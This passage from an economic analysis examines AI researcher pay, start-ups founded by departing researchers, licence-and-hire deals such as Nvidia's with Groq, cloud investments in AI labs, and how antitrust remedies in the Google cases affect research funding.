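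For most start-ups, the pay of ordinary researchers matters more than the pay of stars. A researcher at a large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that a typical colleague would now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, twice as much as the year before (*从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*).

Suppose a large firm offers a researcher $20 million over four years, and a start-up valued at $500 million wants to match the offer. The start-up can afford $2 million in salary over the same period, so it has to provide the other $18 million in shares, which is 3.6% of the company. Because the shares may become worthless, the researcher may count them at only half their official value, and she would then want 7.2%. Ten such hires would take between 36% and 72% of the company, leaving much less for the founders and investors.

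The upper figure assumes that the start-up has to pay in shares. Investors who own parts of many companies can bear the risk more easily than an employee whose income depends on one. If they would pay full value, the start-up could sell them about 3.6% and give the researcher the $18 million in cash. But it would need investors willing to spend that much on one person before there was a product. A researcher who expects the company to grow quickly might accept fewer shares.

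High pay mainly moves money from companies to researchers. It slows research only if it leads people into jobs where they achieve less, or stops useful companies from forming. Over several years, it may also attract more talented people to the field. High pay is an unusual sign of monopoly, because an employer with few rivals can usually pay less. Researchers' pay is high partly because Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same people. Separating DeepMind from Google might raise pay by adding another bidder, unless the separated companies had much less to spend.

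Some start-ups compete by means other than pay. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX recently bought, held daily meetings about how to win over a single candidate. Cursor also gave one classically trained violinist an unusual stringed instrument. Such efforts may sway someone with several excellent offers, but they are unlikely to make up for a pay gap of many millions of dollars.

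### Labs founded by departing researchers

Instead of accepting these offers, well-known researchers can raise money and start their own labs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025). In January 2026, Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two creators of Google's chip-design system AlphaChip, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding*, 2026).

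Lin Junyang led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026. 财经故事荟's *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (2026) reports that investors valued Lin's next company at $2 billion before it had revenue, a product or a public name.

The table repeats the example of the $20 million offer at these valuations.

| Start-up | Valuation | Shares for one hire | Ten hires, shares at full value | Ten hires, shares at half value |
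|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up in the example | $500 million | 3.6% | 36% | 72% |
| Lin Junyang's company | $2 billion | 0.9% | 9% | 18% |
| Ricursive Intelligence | $4 billion | 0.45% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $12 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% | 3% |

Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new company, could hire researchers without giving them shares. It has raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, according to The Korea Daily's *Discovery Loop* (2026), and ten pay packages of $20 million each would use a sixth of that.

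High pay is therefore a much bigger obstacle for founders unknown to investors. This could reduce the range of ideas researchers try, since someone with an unusual approach may not have built a reputation at a famous lab. The examples above do not include such people, because companies that never started do not appear in the news.

Large firms also provide some of the new labs' funding. Google has a stake in Discovery Loop, and Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines and Ricursive. Large firms' profits therefore help researchers to leave these firms as well as to work for them.

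Dean's reasons for leaving bear on whether frontier research needs a giant company. In *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, 刘 (2026) reports that Dean told a Stanford event that everyone in a small company can concentrate on a single goal. Dean added that only companies like Google used to have the computers for large-scale machine learning, but a small team with enough money can now rent them. He is well placed to judge after 27 years at Google, though as a founder he also has good reason to sound confident. But his cloud provider is Google, so his argument is stronger against keeping researchers inside a large firm than against having large firms at all.

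Money does not guarantee that a new lab will keep its staff. Thinking Machines had plenty of money, but it lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, announced her departure in July 2026 and reportedly joined OpenAI, an independent lab, two days later.

### What researchers take with them

When researchers leave, other companies benefit from knowledge that the old employer paid for. This spillover has been very large in AI. People who had worked at Google helped found both of the independent labs at the frontier. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, and Gofman and Jin note that OpenAI paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. Dario Amodei, who had also worked at Google, became OpenAI's vice-president of research and then left to co-found Anthropic with several colleagues.

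The researchers who wrote the transformer paper also moved to many different companies. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring Shazeer and part of the team back, but he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic.

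Defenders of large labs can fairly count this as a benefit, though Google never intended it. If Google had not employed these people, they might have learned less or taken longer to meet. But Google did not provide all of their training, since Sutskever had already helped build AlexNet at a university. And the field benefited only because they could leave.

Much of what departing researchers take with them is practical knowledge that papers leave out. An article in 智能涌现 compares it to a recipe that covers how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, which small tricks work and which expensive experiments failed. One recruiter in the article estimates that only about 200 people in China could lead the first, largest stage of training a big model. After Zhou Chang moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, ByteDance's ability to work with images and video soon improved. The article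 credits him with much of the improvement, but ByteDance was also spending heavily at the time.

Researchers who change employers help labs that are behind catch up, which may be one reason the leading labs now match each other so quickly. Their moves do less to create new centres of research when they go from one large firm to another. For example, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research unit over the past year, according to ChinaTechNews, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

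Departures can also damage the lab that loses people. After Shazeer and Jumper left Google, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reported doubts about whether the company could stay at the frontier. DeepSeek, which is much smaller, has lost leading researchers to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the team's stability his biggest risk, according to 财经故事荟. A lab that expects people to leave may avoid projects that take many years, or let fewer employees see its methods. Nobody has measured whether these losses outweigh the benefits elsewhere. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that they do not, but for each successful lab, departures may have broken up several projects that never became famous.

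### Non-compete clauses

The law partly determines how easily researchers can leave. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join or start a competitor for a set time. California has refused to enforce such clauses since the nineteenth century, with narrow exceptions, such as for people who sell a business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters there, so a researcher can usually leave one of them and start at another within days.

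English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used such clauses for some of its staff in Britain, for up to a year, and had paid people while they were not working. This is the clearest example of talent hoarding in AI, because these researchers produce nothing for DeepMind or anyone else during that time, and a year is very long in frontier AI.

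An employer has more reason to pay for research and to share results among its own staff if departing researchers cannot take its latest methods straight to a rival. This argument is less persuasive because labs in California lack such protection and have still spent more on research than almost anyone else.

In April 2024 the FTC issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-compete clauses nationwide, much as California does. A federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the rules still differ from state to state. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Where Have All the “Creative Talents” Gone?* (2023), a summary of Akcigit and Goldschlag's work, lists as an open question how these clauses affect inventors' choice between large and young companies.

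A breakup of Google would not release DeepMind's British researchers from such clauses unless the court order specifically addressed the clauses. The researchers' contracts would stay with the lab, which could then try to use them to stop the researchers from joining Google.

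## Licence-and-hire deals and investments in start-ups

A large firm can also hire most of a start-up's researchers at once without buying the company. In a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acquihire, the firm takes on the start-up's key staff and pays to use its technology. Google rehired Noam Shazeer from Character.AI this way. The best-documented example is Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, an AI chip designer, in December 2025.

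### What Nvidia got from Groq

Groq's chips are for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the company had about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre graphics processors but faced more competition in inference. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times as energy-efficient as graphics processors for running language models. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that investors had valued Groq at nearly $7 billion that autumn.

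Some reports give the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq as $17 billion and others as $20 billion because the deal had two parts. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records a licence fee of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The other $3 billion was in restricted Nvidia shares for Groq employees who moved to Nvidia, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese report on a shareholders' lawsuit.

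In its accounts, Nvidia values Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on the cost of recreating it. It records another $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to separate assets, and attributes this mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology. On these figures, 85% of the licence fee was for people and what they might invent. The true share may be lower, because technology can be worth far more than it would cost to recreate.

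Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia. Axios reported in the week of the deal that about 90% of the staff would follow. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전*, later reported that 150 to 200 engineers had moved. The figures may be compatible, since the first is a forecast for all employees and the second counts only engineers.

Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts, so Groq still exists and is run by its former finance chief. Groq can also license its technology to others. But it now plans to install Nvidia machines built on that technology, according to *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026).

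### How the deal avoided a merger review

American law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. The rule covers purchases of shares and assets. Taking an exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but taking a non-exclusive one normally doesn't, because the owner can still license the same rights to others. Hiring people doesn't count as a purchase either.

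Federal rules require the authorities to ignore any device companies use to avoid notification and look at the substance of the transaction. The authorities can also challenge a deal that did not require notification. Warren and Blumenthal argue that Nvidia acquired Groq "in all but name", because the licence is worth much less to anyone else now that the engineers who would improve the technology have left. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) quotes Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, who wrote that the structure "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

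The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, summarises a September *New York Times* report that the department could seek fines but was unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. Stanciuc expects a difficult case because competition law generally focuses on changes of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs.

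A fine for failing to notify would be small. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the price Nvidia paid.

Two Groq shareholders, both former engineers who had left before the deal, also object to it and sued in Delaware in October 2026. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they accuse Groq's directors and a former officer of handing over its technology and engineers without a shareholder vote or a proper attempt to get the best price. Groq denies this and says the deal gave investors and employees considerable value, 권 reports.

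The engineers also complain that the $17 billion counts as taxable income for Groq, whereas the price paid in an ordinary takeover would not. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax could reach about $3.6 billion before deductions. Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from its own taxable income, so the two companies together would lose less than that. If they did accept a substantial tax cost, they must have expected some benefit from the structure. Avoiding a long merger review is an obvious one, though Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid acquiring Groq's cloud business.

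### Earlier deals and the companies left behind

The prices and staff numbers in the table come mainly from press reports at the time of each deal. In its deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, Meta bought non-voting shares instead of a licence.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What became of the start-up | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | Turned to AI for businesses | Britain reviewed it as a merger and cleared it |
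| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive and about two-thirds of staff | Continued with a small team | The FTC asked Amazon for details |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Bankrupt in October 2026 | The Justice Department reportedly opened an inquiry |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Chief executive and a small group | Lost large customers and cut 14% of staff | No known challenge |
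| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Cognition, a rival, bought it within days | No known challenge |

The British review of Inflection set a useful precedent. The Competition and Markets Authority decided that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so hiring the team may count as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

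Character.AI kept its chatbot service after its founders left, but gave up training its own large models. It has since declared bankruptcy (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Character.AI announced that a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Google had paid more than 80 times as much for a licence and part of the team. Losing its founders was probably not the only cause of the collapse, because the company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

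Investors usually did better than the start-ups. IEEE ComSoc reports that Inflection used Microsoft's licence fee to pay its investors 1.5 times what they had put in. A company can therefore stop developing leading models without its backers losing money, so its fate is a poor guide to whether similar start-ups will find funding.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

Large technology firms can also get access to a start-up's research without hiring its staff. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) covers three partnerships between AI labs and the large firms that supply their computing power. It draws on the companies' internal documents up to September 2024. The table combines the sums in that report with the latest stakes given earlier.

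| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Cloud spending the lab promised | Latest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | About 27% in October 2025, possibly diluted since |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | 14.6% in November 2026 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 13.4% in November 2026 |

Amazon and Google had invested $41 billion in Anthropic before its listing, nearly four times the amount in the table. Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it at the time.

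Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab promises to spend $4 billion on the company's cloud services, and those services cost the company $2.4 billion to supply. If the company has spare capacity, it effectively pays $2.4 billion for shares worth $4 billion. But if other customers would have paid $4 billion to use the same chips, the company gives up that revenue, and the shares cost it the full $4 billion.

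One of the cloud companies wrote that it would lose little if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the machines or use them itself. The labs got large discounts, and Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The large firms' money thus paid for experiments the labs could hardly have run otherwise.

FTC staff found that, in return, several partnerships gave the cloud companies access to the labs' models, training methods or other core technology, sometimes with the right to sell products based on it. At least one partnership arranged for the partners' employees to work inside each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A cloud company also planned to train its own models on its partner's output. These arrangements can spread new methods faster than publication now does, but each reaches only one large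 firm.

The documents also give mixed evidence on how partnerships affect breadth. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive, so the deal may have added a future competitor. However, executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to pay for the same work twice, through the investment and in their own lab. Such a decision avoids duplicated effort but also removes an independent attempt.

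Partnerships can make it hard for a lab to leave its cloud provider. At least one contract barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Switching clouds can also take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving 17 months later. Changing chips may also mean rewriting software. Other start-ups can suffer too. One cloud company admitted in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, though a general shortage may explain this better than a wish to shut them out.

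FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law and left the effect on competition for a fuller study. According to Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the report's significance is uncertain under the Trump administration because the FTC carried out the study under Biden.

In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first, which gave OpenAI more choice of supplier. But OpenAI remained closely tied to Microsoft, because it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

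### Nvidia's investments and Hugging Face

Nvidia now invests on a similar scale, and many of the companies it backs buy its chips. A quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026) shows that its stakes in private companies rose from $22.3 billion to $42.3 billion in the three months to April 2026, mostly through new investments. A year earlier they stood at $3.2 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) notes that critics call such deals circular when the money goes to customers such as OpenAI. Nvidia has also announced an investment in Anthropic, whose backers therefore include at least four suppliers of chips or cloud computing: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

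In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share open models and data, for $12.9 billion. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" or use the site to hurt rivals. The questions accompany a longer investigation of Nvidia's deals, investments and sales methods. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the authorities can examine it beforehand, which they did not do with the Groq deal.

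The main danger to research is foreclosure, because Hugging Face doesn't compete with Nvidia to make chips. Academics and small companies rely on the site to find models they can study and adapt. Nvidia has a good reason to keep the site widely used, because people who run open models need chips. But it would also gain if versions of models made for its chips worked better, or were easier to find, than other versions. These users could move to another site, but they would lose the convenience of nearly everything being in one place.

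### When a buyout helps research

Investors may fund a start-up only because a larger firm might buy it. Suppose a new chip costs 30 to develop and has a 25% chance of working. If a successful start-up would be worth 100 on its own, the expected return is 25 and investors turn it down. If a dominant firm would pay 240 for it, the expected return is 60 and they fund it. A ban on buyouts would then stop the chip from being developed. But if the start-up would be worth 200 on its own, the expected return is 50 and investors would fund it anyway. The buyout then mainly rewards the start-up's owners and removes a competitor.

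Groq looks more like the second case. It had raised $750 million only a few months before the deal, although some of those investors may have been hoping for a buyout. The high price may still encourage people to back other chip start-ups. But licence-and-hire deals give ordinary employees less reason to join a start-up than normal takeovers do, because the buyer can choose whom to hire and how to pay them. If engineers fear that their shares will be worth little after the founders leave, they will want higher salaries, which young companies can least afford.

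A buyout may also help researchers by giving them more computing power and more customers. Nvidia announced a processor using Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, less than twelve weeks after the licence deal, which is strong evidence that it did not make the deal to keep the technology off the market. The technology may reach many more users through Nvidia than Groq could have served alone.

Google also used the people it hired. FTC staff cite a report that Shazeer became one of three leaders of Gemini work after returning from Character.AI. Google later regained the lead for a time with Gemini 3, though he was one of many contributors. He left for OpenAI 22 months after the deal, so such a deal does not necessarily keep a researcher away from rivals for long.

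The drawback of these deals is that fewer companies pursue separate plans. According to press reports that Warren and Blumenthal cite, OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to use a large amount of Nvidia's inference capacity. Groq's engineers can still improve their design, but Nvidia now decides whether they should pursue a version that would take sales from its graphics processors. This is the replacement effect operating before there is any invention to withhold.

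### Evidence on killer acquisitions

Economists call a purchase a killer acquisition if the buyer stops a project to prevent it from competing with an existing product. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such purchases in the drug industry in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). They followed more than 16,000 drug projects and compared the acquired ones by whether the buyer had an overlapping product, meaning one that treated the same condition in the same biological way.

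Development was 23.4% less likely to continue when the buyer had an overlapping product. The difference was larger where the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years left, as the replacement effect predicts. The economists estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Acquisitions with overlapping products were also unusually common just below the size at which companies had to notify the authorities.

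The last result applies best to AI, because it suggests that buyers arrange deals with the notification rules in mind. The estimate of how many projects buyers kill applies poorly, because a drug patent can stop anyone else from finishing a project, whereas several AI labs can often develop the same capability. Drug companies also run separate projects with recorded stages of testing, so an outsider can see when one stops. A technology firm, by contrast, can close a start-up's product and move the start-up's engineers to something better.

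Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch encountered this difficulty in *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), when they examined 175 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products under their original names, but the economists identified only one possible killer acquisition, Facebook's purchase of the photo app Masquerade. The buyers seemed to want the technology and staff more than the products. The study therefore gives little evidence that technology firms often buy inventions to suppress them, but it can't show what the start-ups would have developed if they had stayed independent.

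### Funding near dominant firms

Buyouts may also discourage investment in similar start-ups, as Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales explain in *Kill Zone* (2020). People who expect a dominant platform to buy a new service and add its best features have less reason to bother switching to it now. The service attracts fewer early users, so the platform can buy it for less, and investors expect a smaller return. The economists found that venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% in the three years after Google and Facebook made large acquisitions of software companies.

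Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer studied many more purchases in *Big Tech platform acquisitions of start-ups and venture capital funding for innovation* (2022) and found the opposite. Venture capital funding in the same line of business rose after the purchases, though the effect faded within several quarters. Both results may be right. Investors can take a small purchase as a sign that a buyer is interested in the field, while a very large one may convince them that the best opportunity has gone. Purchases also tend to come when a field is already fashionable, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the normal rise and fall of investment.

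Neither study covers the recent AI boom, in which investors have put enormous sums into companies that compete with Google. Drug development and consumer software are also imperfect guides to AI, because an AI lab may both compete with a large firm and depend on it for chips and cloud services. Investors might accept strong competition from such a firm but refuse to fund a lab that could lose its computing power. The funding of OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence against a general kill zone around Google, but both secured computing power through deals with large technology firms, and a less famous start-up may not get similar terms.

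## What each competition remedy would do to research

In November 2024 the US government asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in rival AI companies, including Anthropic, and bar it from buying new ones. Anthropic warned that this would make it harder to raise money, and the government dropped the demand in March 2025. Selling the existing shares would not have taken money out of Anthropic, because Google had already paid for them and other investors would have bought them. The ban on new purchases could have cost Anthropic far more, because most of the $41 billion that Google and Amazon invested before its listing came after January 2025.

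The demand came in a case about search engines, in which nobody accused Anthropic or DeepMind of wrongdoing. No court has yet ordered a remedy aimed directly at a frontier AI lab. The orders so far affect research indirectly, through the parent company's income and what rivals can access.

### How AI entered the search case

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default, which people use unless they change a setting. The payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Mehta found that the contracts kept rivals from getting enough queries to improve their results and gave other companies less reason to invest in search. His 2025 ruling on remedies, the US District Court for the District of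 Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, cites testimony that venture investors considered search Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone".

The first witness at the April 2025 remedy hearing described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had done at the 2023 trial. Mehta then treated AI as a reason both to widen his order and to soften it.

Mehta widened the remedy against Google by barring exclusive contracts for its Gemini app as well as for search, and by letting AI developers such as OpenAI apply for the data that Google must share. Google objected that chatbots were not part of the market in which it had broken the law. Mehta relied on the Microsoft case, in which a court had extended an order about browsers and similar software to servers because servers had become the newest threat to Windows.

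Mehta softened the remedy because investors were putting enormous sums into companies that might challenge Google without a court's help. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%. A Google manager testified that no model ever had a significant lead over the others. Mehta wrote that this gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid everyone for default placement if better products appeared.

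His forecast has been more accurate for AI than for search. Independent labs have matched or overtaken Google's models, but Google's search revenue has kept growing. Montoya argues that AI has strengthened Google's position in search. A Google executive gave some evidence for this at the hearing, conceding that American searches had risen by 1.5–2% since the company introduced AI Overviews.

### Selling a product line

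The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once, and its Android phone software later if competition had not recovered within five years. Chrome accounts for 20% of American searches. A sale could have given an AI lab direct access to its users, and an OpenAI manager testified that his company would be interested in buying Chrome.

Mehta refused both sales because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, and because a good product and lawful business decisions had also helped it stay dominant. Under a standard from the Microsoft appeal, a court needs a clearer link between the violation and the monopoly to break up a firm than to restrict its conduct. Selling Chrome also posed practical problems, since the browser depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, and more than 80% of its users live outside the United States.

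Judge Brinkema was also wary of splitting up Google's advertising technology. The Justice Department had called the ad exchange and the software that picks the winning advertisement the "chief weapons" of Google's unlawful campaign. According to TechSpot, Brinkema thought "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" might overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. She and Mehta both worried about damaging products and markets, but neither refused a sale in order to protect DeepMind's research budget.

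Alphabet's accounts give a rough idea of how much research money was at stake. In 2024 the company spent $49 billion on research and development, or 14% of its $350 billion revenue. If every dollar of revenue supports research equally, the $198 billion from search paid for $28 billion of research, and the $30 billion from advertising on other companies' websites and apps paid for about $4 billion. The $4 billion is probably too high, because Google passes most of that advertising revenue on to the websites and app makers. If Google keeps 30%, the share Smith gave for its advertising system, it has $9 billion left before other costs. If it then lost the whole business and took every lost dollar out of research, research spending would fall by at most $9 billion a year.

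The same accounts can be used to estimate the effect of the remedies in the search case. Tasneem Chipty, the government's economist, expected that selling Chrome would move about 7% of searches to rivals, and that banning payments for default placement would move up to 31%. Google handles about 90% of American searches and earns about half its revenue in the United States, so each percentage point is worth roughly $1.1 billion a year.

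| Remedy the government sought | What Google might lose each year | What Google would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of its advertising technology | Up to $9 billion | The sale price, once |
| Sale of Chrome | About $8 billion | The sale price, once |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Up to $34 billion | At least $26 billion a year in payments saved |

Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion, so it could have absorbed either sale without giving up frontier research. It would also have received money for the business it sold. A buyer who expected Chrome to earn $8 billion a year would pay several times that amount for it. The practical objections to these sales are therefore much stronger than the objection that they would reduce research funding. Alphabet could not so easily absorb the loss of most of its search business, but no remedy in either case was likely to cause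 that.

The evidence in favour of selling a product line comes mainly from the 1984 Bell breakup, after which other companies invented more. Picker (2019), in *The Arc of Monopoly*, suggests that the breakup may have mattered most for mobile phones, which were then a new technology. When the government auctioned radio licences for mobile phones in 1994 and 1995, AT&T's former regional companies bid against it. An undivided AT&T would have been the leading potential buyer. Similarly, an independent Chrome might one day choose or finance a competitor to Gemini. An estimate of how many searches move in the first year would not include that benefit.

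The most likely failure is that the separated product gets worse while the market hardly changes. Mehta feared that Chrome would be greatly diminished without Google's systems, and even Chipty did not expect selling it to end Google's dominance, at least in the short term. The other danger is delay. The government sued Google over search in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the appeals are still going on. American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology firms, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

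### Orders about conduct

The ban on default payments was the most far-reaching conduct order the government sought, and it could have left Google with more money for research, contrary to what both sides in the wider argument assume. Many phone makers would probably have kept Google as the default because their customers prefer it. Google would then have received most of the same searches and kept the tens of billions of dollars it had been paying for them. Mehta expected Google to use the windfall to improve its products further.

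A ban on the payments would have left the companies that receive them with less to spend. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. An Apple executive said the company would develop less, though he also accepted that Google's money had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Mehta found Chipty's 31% estimate too speculative and refused the ban, but he offered to reconsider if competition did not recover.

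His order instead forbids exclusive contracts and limits default-placement deals to one year at a time. It lasts six years, and a committee of technical experts helps enforce it. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the final judgment to 5 December 2025. The order does little to Google's research budget or staff. It affects AI mainly by making entry easier, because a phone maker can now install ChatGPT or Claude alongside Gemini without losing Google's payments. Easier entry also gives Google more reason to release what it invents, as it did after ChatGPT appeared.

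Google may still favour Gemini in its own products. The government wanted to forbid this too, but Mehta replied that Meta, Microsoft and xAI all promote their AI through products they own, and that a ban would handicap only Google. His argument is reasonable if AI stays competitive. But Google would still have an advantage over Meta and xAI under equal treatment, because its browser carries a fifth of American searches and they have no equivalent.

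In advertising technology, Brinkema ordered Google to share auction data with competing exchanges as it becomes available. Montoya reports that she rejected nearly all the proposed bans on retaliation and left out DV360, the tool that large advertisers use to buy space. Such orders are most likely to fail because the company finds another way to get the same result. There was evidence at trial that Google had replaced abandoned policies with new ones that also favoured its own business. According to ABC News, the Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect".

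Investors do not seem to expect these orders to hurt Google much. Alphabet's market value rose by $1.3 trillion in the year after Mehta's remedy decision. Most of that rise probably reflects enthusiasm about AI, but it would be unlikely if the orders had seriously reduced the company's ability to pay for research.

Both sides have appealed the search case and jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google wants the court to throw out the 2024 ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government still wants to stop Google's payments for default placement (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states add in a brief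 that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

Google has also appealed in the advertising case and wants to pause a related trial in New York. The publishers oppose the pause, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. After Brinkema refused to order a sale, the Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing that decision, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

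### What IBM and Microsoft did after their cases

IBM and Microsoft both faced government lawsuits that could have broken them up, but neither company was split. Their later history is the closest thing to a test of Smith's preferred policy.

In 1964, when IBM faced strong competition from Honeywell, Sperry Rand and General Electric, it introduced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same software. The new machines were a success, and IBM's annual profit rose from $431 million in 1964 to $934 million in 1969. But they also made nearly all of IBM's older machines obsolete. Thomas Watson Jr., the company's president, decided that IBM should never again announce a technology that would take up more than 25% of its production. Showalter and Edelson add that IBM largely gave up major software development for almost a decade, although its researchers kept proposing new ideas.

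Watson gave two reasons for the limit: IBM could not again make its whole source of revenue obsolete at once, which is the replacement effect, and committing so much of its production to something new was risky. A firm with strong competitors might have the same worry but would be less able to act on it.

IBM charged a single price for machines, software, training and support, so its customers had little reason to buy programs from anyone else. IBM began charging separately for much of its software in 1969, the year the government sued it. Showalter and Edelson treat this as a direct response to the government's case and to private lawsuits, and say it "gave birth to the entire software industry".

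The lawsuits against IBM deserve only some of the credit for the independent software industry, which had begun to form before IBM started charging separately for software. Applied Data Research, an independent company, had already received the first software patent in 1968. The System/360 had also created a large market for outside programs, because one program could now run on many machines. But it is hard to sell a product that customers already get from IBM at no extra charge, so the change in pricing probably helped the industry grow sooner. If so, the threat of a ruling had an effect even though the government dropped its case in 1982, after 13 years, without winning any remedy.

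A judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2001. The settlement that followed let computer makers install competing software and required Microsoft to disclose how other programs could work with Windows. It did not quickly restore competition among browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer still had more than 90% of the market in 2003, and Firefox did not appear until 2004.

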